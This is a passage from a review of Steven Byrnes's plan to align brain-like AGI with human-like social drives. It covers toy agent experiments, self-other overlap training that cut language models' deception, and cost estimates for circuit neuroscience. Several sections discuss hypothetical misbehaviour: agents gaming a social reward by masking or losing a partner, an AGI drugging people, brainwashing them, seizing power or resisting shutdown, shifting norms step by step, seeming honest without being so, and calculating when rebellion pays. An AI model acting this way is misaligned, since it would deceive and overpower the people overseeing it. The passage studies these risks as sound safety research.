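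This circle's most substantial results are about testing agents in general. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) describes nine small grid worlds in which agents have to eat enough but not too much, balance food against water, leave resources time to regrow, or share. Pihlakas joined aintelope in 2023, several other members contributed code, and part of the funding came through the project.

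In the sharing world, two agents need the same food tile and only one can eat at a time. An agent scores whenever it lets the other eat. Pihlakas trained three standard learning algorithms, in several variants, for about a million steps each. One set of tests used the same room layout as training and another used new layouts.

| World | Random actions | Best trained agent, new layouts | Best trained agent, same layout | Hand-written rules |
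|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited food is good | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.75 | 19.90 |
| Too much food is bad | −90.75 | −90.68 | −72.91 | 8.20 |
| Two agents share food | About −87.5 | −81.79 | −3.64 | 41.50 to 48.50 |

When more food was always better, the best of the three algorithms was nearly perfect, but in new layouts the worst did no better than random actions. When the agents had to stop eating at some point, even the best one scored much closer to random actions than to the hand-written rules. In the sharing world, one agent learned to share tolerably well in a familiar room, but in new rooms the best agent did only slightly better than random actions. Testing only in the familiar room would have made the cooperation reward look much more effective than it was.

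Hand-written rules worked well in both worlds, so the tasks are possible. Longer training or larger networks might have helped the learners. Average scores can also hide rare but severe failures. Pihlakas mentions experiments in which one type of agent performed notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave similar problems as text to two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. At each of 100 turns, the model read the current levels and its latest rewards and replied with how much to consume. Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to keep near its target. When they had two, they often began well but then drove one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini began raising its consumption by 5 units at nearly every turn. By the end, it was consuming 325 units per turn, and the level was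 about 11,000 above its target of 100. Under the published formula, it was then losing about 110,000 points per turn and gaining 325.

These models are far weaker than the ones in use in late 2026, and newer ones may not fail like this. The rewards were also only described to the models, not used to train them. The result is a reason for caution about giving a language model a bounded goal as an instruction, but it doesn't show what would happen if a model were trained with such a goal as its reward function.

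Neither set of experiments includes Byrnes's circuit. The trained agents had no detector for other agents, and none read out another agent's feelings.

### Self-other overlap in language models

A different approach changes how a model represents other people instead of what it gets rewarded for. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from research on empathy. Unusually altruistic people show more overlap between the brain's responses to their own pain and to other people's, and people with psychopathic traits show less.

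The training uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, the model is described as wanting to steal an item and must suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar named Bob wants the item and the model must suggest a room to Bob. The program runs both prompts, compares the model's internal activity at one layer, and adjusts the model to make its activity on the two prompts more alike. Training three models five times each took about 65 minutes in total.

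Carauleanu and colleagues then tested whether the models would send Bob to the wrong room:

| Model | Deceived Bob before | When told to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

Scores on a general ability test barely changed for Mistral and fell by about 5% for the other two models. The models could also still distinguish Bob's beliefs from their own. In a test where Bob and the model had seen an object in different places, two models stayed at 100% and CalmeRys dropped to about 95%.

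The models might have learned something narrower than honesty. When a model suggests a room to itself, it names the one with the valuable item. Training it to process the Bob prompt more like that one could teach it to name the valuable room to anybody, without changing how it regards people. This would fit Mistral's results, since it still deceived Bob 99.7% of the time after training in a treasure hunt with a different story. But the two larger models stopped deceiving him altogether in the treasure hunt, which is hard to explain as a habit specific to rooms and burglars.

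Deception fell in all three models, but it is less certain that more overlap was the reason. In Gemma, the overlap measure that Carauleanu and colleagues used for the other two models didn't change on average. They found more overlap only when they looked at a different set of layers.

Byrnes argues that a brain learns to tell apart situations with different rewards, and the same may be true of these models. If developers later trained one of them on tasks that rewarded deceiving Bob, the overlap might gradually disappear, because nothing in the new training would maintain it. Testing this would take few resources. The method is also designed to produce honesty, which doesn't require concern for others. For example, a model that truthfully tells a burglar where the valuables are isn't showing concern for anyone else in the house.

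### Gaming a social drive

In Yoshida and Man's worlds, the only way to improve the Partner's expression is to feed it. Suppose the Possessor in the corridor could also put a mask on the Partner that shows the expression of a perfectly fed agent. In that experiment the drive is energy squared, β is 100 and w is 0.5. If the Partner's energy is −0.6, the two options compare like this:

```
feed the Partner once: 100 * 0.5 * (0.36 - 0.25) = 5.5
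mask the Partner:      100 * 0.5 * (0.36 - 0)    = 18
```

A mask would give the agent more than three times as much reward as a meal, without the walk. The agent that decodes expressions has a drive about expressions, which a mask can satisfy, just as fake fur can partly satisfy a drive in Liu and colleagues' mice. The published results don't show this problem because the agent had no masks.

The Partner's death raises a similar problem. In the original worlds, death ends the episode. If the world continued, the designer would have to decide what a dead partner adds to the agent's drive. If the partner's term dropped out, the death of a partner at −0.9 would give the agent a reward of 40.5, because the agent's drive would immediately fall by 0.81 × 50.

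Exploits like these can turn up even in very simple systems. In *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026), tiny controllers took turns steering a body through a virtual dish. Controllers that kept the body near food lasted longer and left more mutated copies. Selection favored a constant backward push over steering by sensors. The push froze the body's heading and, combined with a weak built-in guidance signal, parked it just inside the food zone. A hand-built steering controller did better, so selection had produced an easier but less effective strategy. When Shkolnikov made the guidance signal out of date, the push stopped working and the controllers began to use their sensors.

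Toy worlds could also be used to check whether a drive can be exploited, which most of these studies neglect. A researcher can add masks, false signals and ways to get rid of the partner, and see whether an agent with a given drive uses them. If it does, a designer has good reason to distrust the drive elsewhere. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because the researcher can include only the exploits that somebody has thought of.

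### Why results from weak agents may not carry over

A weak agent may behave well because it has no better option. Yoshida and Man's Possessor has only two actions in the simplest world, and one of them is kind. Sanyal's planner looks ten steps ahead with six actions, which allows about 60 million plans, but those plans can do little except move the agent or the food. An agent that could act in the real world would have far more ways to raise the same reward, and a better planner would find more of them. The agent's behavior could therefore change completely even if its reward function stayed the same.

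Byrnes worries most about agents starting to seek power and resist shutdown. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he says these behaviors aren't inevitable, but become likely in reinforcement learning agents that are capable enough and care about future outcomes. A designer can learn little about this from a toy agent that never resists shutdown, because the agent doesn't represent the possibility of being shut down.

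More ability can also help. Self-other overlap training generalized better in the two larger language models than in the small one, although the three differ in more than size. In Pihlakas's sharing world with new layouts, GPT-4o mini scored 11.35, while the best agent trained from scratch scored −81.79. GPT-4o mini had only one trial, but it started with a general knowledge of sharing that the other agents lacked. A more capable agent may be better both at understanding what its designer meant and at finding ways around it, and experiments at one level of ability can't show which effect will be stronger.

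Failures in short training runs don't reliably predict failures in longer ones either. An agent that still overeats after a million training steps might learn to stop after a billion, so Pihlakas's low scores are a poor reason to give up on homeostatic rewards.

### A stronger test of Byrnes's circuit

A fair test would need a learner that builds its own unlabeled model of the world. MuZero, the game-playing program from Byrnes's thought experiment, already learns such a model of its games. The designers could add only what Byrnes attributes to the Steering Subsystem: crude detectors for other agents, the social attention reflex, a predictor for the agent's own pleasure, the gate, a friend/enemy setting and an arousal signal. They could not connect another agent's energy or expression to the reward.

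The first test is whether the predictor picks up other agents' feelings at all. If it doesn't, Byrnes's answer to the symbol grounding problem fails in a case that ought to be easy. If it does, researchers can look for behavior that nobody programmed. According to Byrnes, the wish to be liked should emerge because the detectors react most strongly to eye contact. Agents with such detectors should therefore work harder for partners who face them than for partners who don't, and this difference should shrink if researchers make the detectors respond equally to every direction of gaze.

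A second check concerns the claim that learning has to stop while the agent attends to someone else. Yoshida and Man's decoder could be a cheap first version. It trained only on the Possessor's own expression. Suppose it also trained on the Partner's expression, still with the Possessor's energy as the right answer. Assume that the two energies are unrelated, vary over the same range and average 0, and that the decoder sees both expressions equally often without knowing whose they are. Half of the examples now pair an expression with the correct energy and half pair it with an unrelated one, so the decoder makes the smallest error by halving its estimates:

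```
estimate of Partner's energy = 0.5 * true energy
estimate of Partner's drive  = 0.25 * true drive
```

The coupling would fall to a quarter of its strength. If the decoder could identify whose expression it was receiving, its best estimate for the Partner would always be 0, and the coupling would disappear. If the agents still helped, Byrnes would have to explain why his circuit needs to switch off learning.

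The researchers should write down their predictions before running the tests, because Byrnes's theory is flexible enough to explain many outcomes afterward. The tests should include partners who fake distress, partners whose expressions differ from the agent's own, and chances for the agent to tamper with the signals. The researchers should then repeat the tests with increasingly large learners. If agents switched from helping to tampering above some size, designers would have an early warning that tests at a single size can't provide.

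A completely successful test would show that the circuit can do what Byrnes says it does, which nobody has shown yet. It would not show whether human brains use this circuit, since other rewards could produce the same behavior. The most informative test also requires the most capable and brain-like learner, and some of the people involved are wary of helping others build one. The aintelope team, for example, kept its code in a private repository because of its potential impact.

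## From human drives to the reward function of an AGI

Even if neuroscientists found Byrnes's circuit in the brain just as he drew it, a developer writing an AGI's reward function would still have to decide how much of the circuit to copy and what to change. Byrnes spent about four months of 2026 on that problem and published the results in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which he describes as an interconnected mess of ideas in great need of scrutiny.

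In the scenario Byrnes assumes, someone has built a brain-like AGI that pursues its reward with no concern for people. It needs little computing power, so other groups will probably have their own within a year or two, and efforts to pause AI have already failed. The programmers know they have a problem and ask him what code to write. He thinks this scenario would probably end in human extinction, so he is comparing plans that are all likely to fail.

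### Which drives to copy

Byrnes would keep Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and leave out the two hostile rewards that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights. The only change his circuit needs is to fix the friend/enemy parameter so that everyone registers as a friend. He thinks an AGI without spite could still stand up to bullies, because it could sympathize with the victims and work out that stopping the bully would help them.

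He also sees no use for loneliness, play, love or lust in alignment. But he told a reader that if one AGI ended up in charge, anything its designers left out, including laughter and love, might be permanently missing from the future.

Leaving out an emotion could also damage the drives Byrnes wants to keep. In his theory, people read others' feelings using predictors trained on their own feelings. Suppose Ana is consumed by spite toward a former business partner. An AGI that has never felt spite might understand that Ana is spiteful, but no predictor would link that fact to its reward function, so it might not react to her state at all. Byrnes suggests giving the AGI a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, or finding a way to label the emotion that doesn't require the AGI to feel it.

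One reader doubted that the friendly and hostile halves can be separated, because whatever produces the friendly half probably tends to produce the hostile one too. Byrnes suspects that different groups of cells in the hypothalamus handle friends and enemies. If experimenters find the enemy group, they could test this by silencing it and checking whether the animal still responds normally to a companion's distress. There is reason for caution, because care and attack cells in mice inhibit each other, so removing one group also leaves the other less inhibited.

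### Why sympathy is not enough

Sympathy Reward makes an agent want people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, by whatever means. Suppose an ordinary life averages 2 on a pleasure scale and a heavily drugged one averages 9. An AGI that cares only about feelings gains 7 points for each person it drugs, and their objections count only as brief displeasure beforehand. Byrnes imagines it strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replacing humanity with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. It would also have reason to seize power and resist shutdown, since both would help it reach its goal.

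Most people don't treat their friends this way, which Byrnes credits to Approval Reward. It leads people to take pride in keeping their word, following norms and respecting what others want. He compares the resulting desires to virtue ethics, the school of moral philosophy that focuses on character, because they are partly about what kind of person one is being now.

Developers might prefer to skip the virtues and give the AGI a better goal, such as whatever people would want if they knew more. Byrnes doesn't know how to install a goal that complicated in a brain-like AGI. He has ideas for installing simpler goals, but those goals go wrong. An AGI that wants people to be pleased with its answers right away will aim to be convincing, and people find some incorrect answers convincing. One that wants people to be pleased in the long run has a reason to take over and brainwash them.

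The plan depends on the balance between Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Byrnes finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to predict, and the effects of both together harder still. To set the balance, designers would need not only a wiring diagram but also a measure of how strongly each reward responds in people who turn out kind. In Byrnes's theory, that strength depends on measurable quantities, such as how much arousal jumps at eye contact compared with a distant voice.

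### Whom the AGI cares about

An AGI with these drives could still apply them to the wrong things. It might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes thinks that in humans, innate detectors for faces, voices, movement and touch determine the clear cases of what the drives apply to. Less clear cases vary between people and cultures. Some people care about flies, and someone who regards bees as little machines may change their mind after reading a blog post or noticing that their friends care about bees.

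Motivated reasoning complicates this further. People escape unpleasant sympathy by deciding that someone doesn't deserve it, and an AGI might decide the same about anyone whose suffering would take a lot of resources to prevent.

Byrnes would build the detectors with ordinary machine learning and tune them to respond only to people. Animals would then do well to the extent that people want them to, and he says people mostly do want this when it requires no sacrifice. Farm animals are a large exception because treating them well is expensive. Another reader pointed out that concern can also fade with geographic or ideological distance. Someone twice as far away counts a quarter as much if concern falls with the square of distance, but a sixteenth as much if it falls with the fourth power, in which case the AGI may end up serving one country at the expense of the others.

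Neuroscientists could help with the detectors by finding out what triggers them, much as Liu and colleagues found that fake fur partly satisfies a lonely mouse. Finding out how people switch off their sympathy would be harder and probably more useful, because a designer would want to leave that ability out of an AGI.

### Kindness without a balance of power

People are mostly kind to others who could embarrass or punish them. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether their kindness would survive without that threat, and he presents the question as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist.

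The pessimist points out that the wish for approval makes people chase prestige. A superintelligence with the same wish could brainwash humans into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more. The motive to be honest may be no safer. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would catch, so imagining getting caught would not deter it.

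The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes adds evidence from his own reactions. He dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but he barely minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public if he is confident he's right. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his image of himself as honest and correct.

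The pessimist doubts that such an image can last without real encounters, because people often start behaving badly or irrationally in isolation or when they have unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who in Byrnes's view stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. Byrnes concludes that virtues can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in certain setups. His evidence is thin, consisting mostly of one man's introspection and one politician who, as Byrnes acknowledges, never had absolute power.

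In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, he says a broader version of this worry is probably his biggest concern about the approach. Human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed and lives in a human society among rough equals, and these conditions may have to hold for as long as the agent runs. He doubts that developers can provide them.

An AGI's speed alone could make it hard to give it a humanlike upbringing. Byrnes has estimated that a brain-like AGI might think 1,000 times faster than a person, though he is unsure of the figure. At that speed, the AGI would experience a one-minute wait for someone's answer as about 17 hours. A week of training could contain roughly 20 years of experience, but 2,000 hours of conversation with people would take 12 weeks even without breaks. Companies that skipped the conversations would finish first. Running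 many copies in parallel or having the AGI learn mostly from sped-up videos would help, but both make its upbringing less like a human one.

*Alignment is social*, a talk at a machine learning conference, describes the fundamental alignment challenge of human societies as getting self-interested people to act in ways that are good for others. If institutions are responsible for much of that good behavior, a perfect copy of human instincts would include only part of what makes people behave well. Neuroscience could at least show how long those instincts last without support from institutions. Byrnes's account of pride relies on predictors that respond to imagined approval. Experimenters would need to test whether such predictors weaken when real approval stops, and whether some adjustable setting controls how fast they weaken.

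### Hinton's maternal instinct

Parents are far more powerful than their babies and usually treat them well. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has drawn on this to suggest that developers give AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He says a mother and her baby are the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

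Hinton also argues that the instinct would last. According to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he told a festival in Tenerife that a mother may wish she could sleep through her baby's crying, but she wouldn't want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. For the same reason, an AI that could rewrite its own code would leave its concern for people alone. The argument is good as far as it goes, because an agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now. But the same reasoning would also lead an AI to keep a bad goal, and it doesn't explain how to install a good one. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports that he called the idea "the best I can do here, so far" at a talk in Toronto.

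Critics have objected to the metaphor on several grounds:

- Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, questions whether the instinct exists as Hinton describes it. Many mothers don't bond with their babies immediately, and research finds that the bond often develops through learning.
- Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, wants governance and accountability instead of a dated view of motherhood.
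- *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, an essay by a mother of two, says that the instinct fades with exhaustion and time, and that some mothers disguise domination as care. A commenter added that even a perfect AI mother would keep humanity in permanent infancy.

The point about learning is weaker against Byrnes's program, which expects an innate drive to need years of experience before it produces anything like love. In Asterisk, Marblestone suggests that Byrnes's framework could turn Hinton's "wacky-sounding idea" into an actual, if speculative, research program. That program could build on existing research, because parenting is one of the best-studied social drives in mice. The mouse results also support the complaint that the instinct is unreliable, since an animal's reproductive state can switch it from caring for young to attacking them. A designer would have to copy the caring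 state and make sure the AGI stayed in it.

Parental care may survive an imbalance of power because it doesn't depend on the baby's opinion of the parent. In this respect it is more like Sympathy Reward, which leads to an AI putting people on heroin drips, than Approval Reward. An AI with a parental drive would need something else to make it respect the wishes of adults.

### Whether a goal can wear down a virtue

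Suppose an AGI wants to maximize pleasure but is also proud of following society's norms. Drugging everyone would violate those norms, so Byrnes's pessimist expects the AGI to influence the norms instead, a little each year and perhaps without quite meaning to, until people accept the drugs. Alignment researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. If developers block one route to a goal, a capable agent takes the closest route still open.

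The optimist answers that an AGI with real virtues would notice the pattern and disapprove. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, while a single dominant AGI could plan ahead to protect what it values. The pessimist objects that virtues were supposed to be safe because they weren't plans for the future. The optimist replies by comparing virtues to a life story, in which an AGI could want to be a good character today and also want the story to turn out well.

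The optimist also argues that some intermediate strength of Sympathy Reward should do some good without overriding everything else, since an extremely strong one makes the AGI ruthless and an extremely weak one has no effect. Byrnes admits that this argument isn't airtight. Hamidi and Deacon's foraging animal shows how it could fail. As the penalty for danger rose, the animal jumped from always foraging to always hiding. An AGI that added up sympathy and pride might switch just as abruptly from one to the other.

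*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) explores an alternative to adding rewards together. In a small simulated world, a "mother" network trains a "child" network to bring water to thirsty people, while the child also earns reward for a task of its own. People supply a fixed list of harms, and the child learns to judge how acceptable each action is for the person it affects. A veto then removes unacceptable actions before the child's own reward is considered.

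Balogh proves that care has to come from outside the child's own objective. If that objective and the child's inputs don't depend on what happens to other people, changing which outcomes count as harmful makes no difference to what the child learns. He also shows that safeguards weaker than a veto can fail as the child's own reward grows. For example, a penalty of 20 for ignoring a thirsty person will deter a child that could earn 6 by doing so, but not one that could earn 60.

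Balogh tested the veto by raising the child's reward for its own task to 6 and then to 60. With the veto, the child never gave anyone poisoned water in five runs. Without it, the child was still poisoning people in three runs at the end of an earlier phase, even though it had judged the actions correctly. In one run, the child kept failing to help people in time, with or without the veto.

A strict priority can protect a virtue that a weighted sum would not, but only if the agent recognizes harm correctly. The child in Balogh's work sorts every situation into one of 27 types. Those types are not enough when two people ask for water at once or the water can run out, and the old judgments then permit actions they should forbid. A veto might also fail to stop an AGI from slowly changing norms, because no single step has to count as a harm.

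Mice settle some conflicts between drives in the lateral hypothalamus, possibly without using reward. If researchers found that certain social drives act as limits there, rather than just competing with other drives on strength, designers would have a biological example of the kind of priority Balogh wrote by hand.

### Three things to build

Byrnes divides the engineering into three problems:

| Problem | Options | Byrnes's view |
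|---|---|---|
| Label the AGI's concepts of human emotions | Give it similar emotions; find its concepts and label them; write the concepts by hand | Leans toward finding and labeling them |
| Make it use those concepts when it thinks about people | Copy the brain's method | Sees no other plausible plan |
| Make those thoughts trigger reward | Show it videos of people and let it talk with them | Sees no other plausible plan |

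An AGI with human-like emotions could label its concepts the way Byrnes thinks people do, with predictors that learn from its own feelings. Otherwise, it could watch videos of people until it forms concepts that help it predict their behavior, and programmers could search its internals for the concept of, say, embarrassment. Byrnes thinks writing the concepts by hand probably makes no sense. Programmers could easily list the emotions, but the AGI has to learn how each one connects to countless sights, sounds and situations.

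All three options would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions and moods, which nobody has. Byrnes thinks one might come from a complete human connectome and an enormous amount of work to interpret it. He doesn't know whether the fragments that psychologists and neuroscientists already have would be enough.

An AGI that has the concepts won't necessarily apply them to the person in front of it. To make it do so, Byrnes would copy his proposed detectors and social attention reflex, and make paying attention to people mildly rewarding in itself. A confirmed circuit would be most useful here, because he has no backup plan. If neuroscientists found that the brain has no such reflex, he would need to find out what the brain does instead.

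Videos could supply Sympathy Reward, because an AGI can see that a stranger on a screen is happy, but not Approval Reward, because the stranger isn't reacting to the AGI. For Approval Reward, the AGI would need live conversations in which somebody asks it to solve a problem and is pleased with the solution. Developers could use software that recognizes particular people to choose whose approval counts, which Byrnes notes parents can't do with their teenagers.

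Even when the AGI wants the right person's approval, it may learn to seek that approval rather than to be correct. Suppose that person, Hugh, approves of 100 answers, of which 90 are correct and 10 are convincing but wrong. Seeking his approval is rewarded 100 times and being correct is rewarded 90 times, so training favors seeking approval. Byrnes also expects an agent to learn how to *seem* honest before it learns to be honest, because how it comes across predicts the other person's immediate reaction.

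### The visceral reaction updating dilemma

Anything that labels an AGI's thoughts as good or bad must either keep learning or eventually stop, and Byrnes finds both options unacceptable. He calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" because the labels train the AGI's equivalent of gut reactions.

A panel of people could mark the AGI's statements as honest or dishonest, and a predictor could learn from their marks. If the predictor keeps learning, it will eventually meet cases the panel gets wrong. For example, the AGI might become so persuasive that the panel marks misleading statements as honest, and the predictor would learn to approve of them. If the predictor stops learning before then, it keeps the panel's original standard, but the AGI's concepts keep changing as it learns about the world. A predictor that recognized lies in ordinary sentences may not react usefully when the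 AGI starts exchanging a new kind of data with copies of itself.

Developers face a related dilemma over whether to lock in any of an AGI's values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If they don't, they can't predict what the AGI will want after radical changes in technology. Locking some in rules out moral progress and may result in something brittle.

Byrnes points out that human societies face both dilemmas too, so the dilemmas can't prove that alignment is impossible. Where he has to choose, he leans toward letting the AGI keep updating, as people do now, rather than locking its values in. He hopes the AGI would use foresight to protect the values it cares about, but this depends on its caring about the right ones while its gut reactions are still changing.

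Experimenters could study the question in his own circuit, in which predictors stop learning while a person attends to somebody else's feelings. Neuroscientists would need to measure when each kind of predictor learns, how fast, and whether any stop for good, as a gosling's mother detector seems to. An AGI that learned for the equivalent of thousands of years would still be far outside the range of those measurements.

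### An AGI that takes pride in finding the truth

Byrnes describes two ways Bob could become a proud wine connoisseur. Bob might admire people who love wine and copy them. Or he might love wine first, come to admire others who love it too, and then feel proud of being the kind of person he admires. Byrnes calls these "person-first" and "desire-first", and prefers the second for an AGI because it relies less on pleasing anyone in particular.

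The desire he has in mind is a dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding. Any capable agent will want to understand things, but it may keep what it learns to itself or lie about it. He thinks this delight, combined with Approval Reward, can grow into pride in being honest and clear with other people. He explains his own scrupulous honesty this way, and admits he may like the plan partly because it would give an AGI some of his own temperament.

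Byrnes isn't sure how private delight leads to public honesty. He once attributed part of it to the mistaken assumption that other people share one's interests, which an intelligent AGI would correct. He now suspects a kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others, which might persist without any false belief. But this resembles the idea in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, which he rejected because the brain would learn to tell the two kinds of thought apart. He needs to explain why the same objection wouldn't apply to cross-talk. He considers this a relatively concrete question and wants to resolve it.

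The finished AGI would be able to read every book and website but change none of them. It would try to work out how to protect the world from a dangerous superintelligence, and explain the options to people. Byrnes calls this his favorite plan, and adds that "I hate it and expect it to fail". He has compared it with several other things an AGI might want:

| What the AGI wants | Byrnes's main objection |
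|---|---|
| To understand the danger and explain the options | People may not believe it or act in time |
| To remove the danger by itself | It would almost certainly escape human control, so its idea of a good future would have to be right |
| To solve one self-contained technical problem | He can't think of one that would be enough |
| To be a helpful assistant | It would tend to tell people what they want to hear |

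The favorite plan can also turn into the second one, because an AGI that cares too much about the future may stop explaining and act on its own. If it cares too little, it won't concentrate on what matters. Byrnes thinks a level of concern between the two can work because some people seem to have it.

Another reader doubted that people like this are really motivated by truth, suggesting that they may unconsciously choose among endless topics based on status. Byrnes replied that people sometimes stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it, so they can feel pride without gaining status. This matters for the plan because an AGI that copied such people would copy their actual motives.

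A different reader argued that developers could avoid the problem by making AIs risk-averse, so that they would accept a modest, reliable payment over a gamble on taking power. Byrnes answered with an example in which a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and failure means catastrophe for the AI. If people are less than 50% likely to follow the AI's honest advice, and ignoring it leads to the same catastrophe, even a very cautious AI does better to rebel. The reader responded that people could defer to the AI. Byrnes objected that an AI with that much freedom could take what it wanted without risk.

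*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* challenges the assumption that designers need human motives as a model. It argues that an AI's version of virtue can be quite alien, provided the AI behaves safely whenever it actually gets a chance to go rogue. The essay concedes that this doesn't solve the nearest unblocked strategy problem. If it is right about the rest, developers could rely on much less neuroscience. Byrnes is open to something like this. He says it would be surprising if the best plan for alignment were to copy biology, and he wants a general language for describing innate drives, with human ones as a special case.

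For now he values the human example because people can check a plan against experience. They know what vanity, loyalty and guilt do to someone, and they can look for the same failures in an AGI. He also plans to study why some people become sincerely truth-seeking and others don't. But nobody has experience of a mind with human drives and far greater ability than any human. Marblestone warns in Asterisk that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

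## How far along the program is, and how long the rest would take

Researchers have nearly finished some parts of the program and barely begun others. The table compares the seven cases, with a judgment about what mainly holds each one back.

| Case | What it supplies | What exists | What is missing | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed circuit | A hypothesis to test | A detailed sketch with guessed locations | Cells that carry out its key steps | Money for experiments |
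| Cell-type atlases | A parts list, with genes for targeting each part | Nearly complete mouse atlases and one detailed atlas of the human hypothalamus | What most of the types do | Money |
| Wiring diagrams | Which cells connect to which | Whole fly brains and a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex | Any mammal's hypothalamus | Money for the hypothalamus, new methods for a whole brain |
| Loneliness in mice | An example of a confirmed drive | Cells that raise and lower the need for company | Where the brain stores the need | Money for more studies like it |
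| Equations for reward | Amounts that a learner can train on | A formula for needs that have a set point | Measured values, and a formula for compassion | New ideas |
| Artificial agents | A check on what a drive does to a learner | Helpful agents whose designers connected the partner's need to the reward | A test of Byrnes's circuit | New methods, since nobody has a brain-like learner |
| Application to AGI | A usable reward function | A favorite plan that Byrnes expects to fail | A reason to expect kindness from an AGI far more powerful than people | New ideas |

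More money could produce a lot of progress in the first four rows because the methods mostly exist, but it can't reliably produce the ideas that the last row needs. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes describes this difference in his own work, comparing neuroscience in 2024 to zipping down a street and alignment in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud.

One reason he gives is that neuroscientists have already collected a great deal of evidence about the brain, but nobody can experiment on a brain-like AGI yet. Another is that a question about the brain definitely has an answer, while the alignment problem might not. He also says that his remaining confusions about the brain are small and surrounded by things he thinks he understands. A rough estimate of how long the neuroscience would take is therefore possible, but there is little basis for estimating how long the last row would take.

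### A rough estimate for the circuits

Byrnes writes in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023) that much of the hypothalamus and brainstem consists of hundreds of idiosyncratic circuits, each with a specific job. Researchers have studied the hunger circuits thoroughly because of obesity, but they mostly haven't tried to measure circuits with no link to a well-studied disease.

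Converting "hundreds" into a number of years requires the following assumptions, all of which are guesses. The loneliness study offers some guidance, though. Its first version appeared in 2023 and its final version in 2025, so five years from start to finish seems plausible.

- There are 300 cell groups to study.
- Each group takes four people five years, or 20 person-years.
- Fifty teams work at the same time, and each starts on a new group as soon as it finishes the last.
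- Each person costs $200,000 a year, including animals and equipment.
- One study is enough for each group.

The total is 6,000 person-years and $1.2 billion. Each team has to study six groups in a row, which takes 30 years.

The program may need to study only a few of these cell groups. In Byrnes's theory, a single circuit produces both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, the two drives he would copy into an AGI. If that circuit involves ten cell groups, ten teams could study them in five years, which would take 200 person-years and cost $40 million.

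Automation would shorten both estimates. Suppose half of the five years is spent on tasks AI could do ten times faster, such as analyzing images and writing code, and the other half on surgery and work with live animals. The study would then take 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75 years.

| | Today's pace | AI speeds up half the work tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 groups, 50 teams | 30 years, 6,000 person-years | 16.5 years, 3,300 person-years |
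| Ten relevant groups, ten teams | 5 years, 200 person-years | 2.75 years, 110 person-years |

The bottom row is optimistic because it assumes researchers already know which ten groups to study. If they had to examine 50 candidates just as thoroughly to find the right ten, the work would take 1,000 person-years and $200 million. Ten teams would need 25 years at today's pace. Some of the work also has to be done in order. For example, nobody can trace the social attention reflex as Byrnes proposes until somebody finds a detector for other people. Two rounds of five-year studies would take ten years no matter how many teams there were.

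One study per group is probably too few as well. The loneliness study was unusually thorough, but it didn't show how the brain stores the need for company. If each group needed three such studies, every figure in the table would triple.

All of these figures are for mice. Byrnes has "serious concerns" that the innate drives behind human social life differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. Checking the results in people would take more time, and experimenters can't switch human cell types on and off as they do in mice.

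### How much AI speeds up neuroscience

The clearest evidence of a speedup comes from brain mapping. Google's PATHFINDER software has already sped up proofreading. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne expect the cost of a mouse connectome to fall from around $1 billion to about $30 million. They attribute the drop partly to AI that traces neurons, and partly to faster microscopes, better ways of expanding tissue, and protein barcodes.

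This doesn't show that AI speeds up circuit studies nearly as much, because circuit studies, unlike mapping, depend on the behavior of live animals. The loneliness study, for instance, involved days of isolation and weeks of waiting that software can't shorten. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the study in the estimate above would still take 2.5 years.

AI research is speeding up, according to METR, an independent evaluator that examined progress at the AI company Anthropic in the fall of 2026. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI is causing perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. But Anthropic's experiments run on computers, so that figure can't be applied directly to work with mice.

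AI might help neuroscientists more by choosing good experiments than by automating the work. In the estimate above, knowing which ten of the 50 candidates to study saves 800 person-years, while automating half the work on all 50 saves 450.

### Mapping megaprojects

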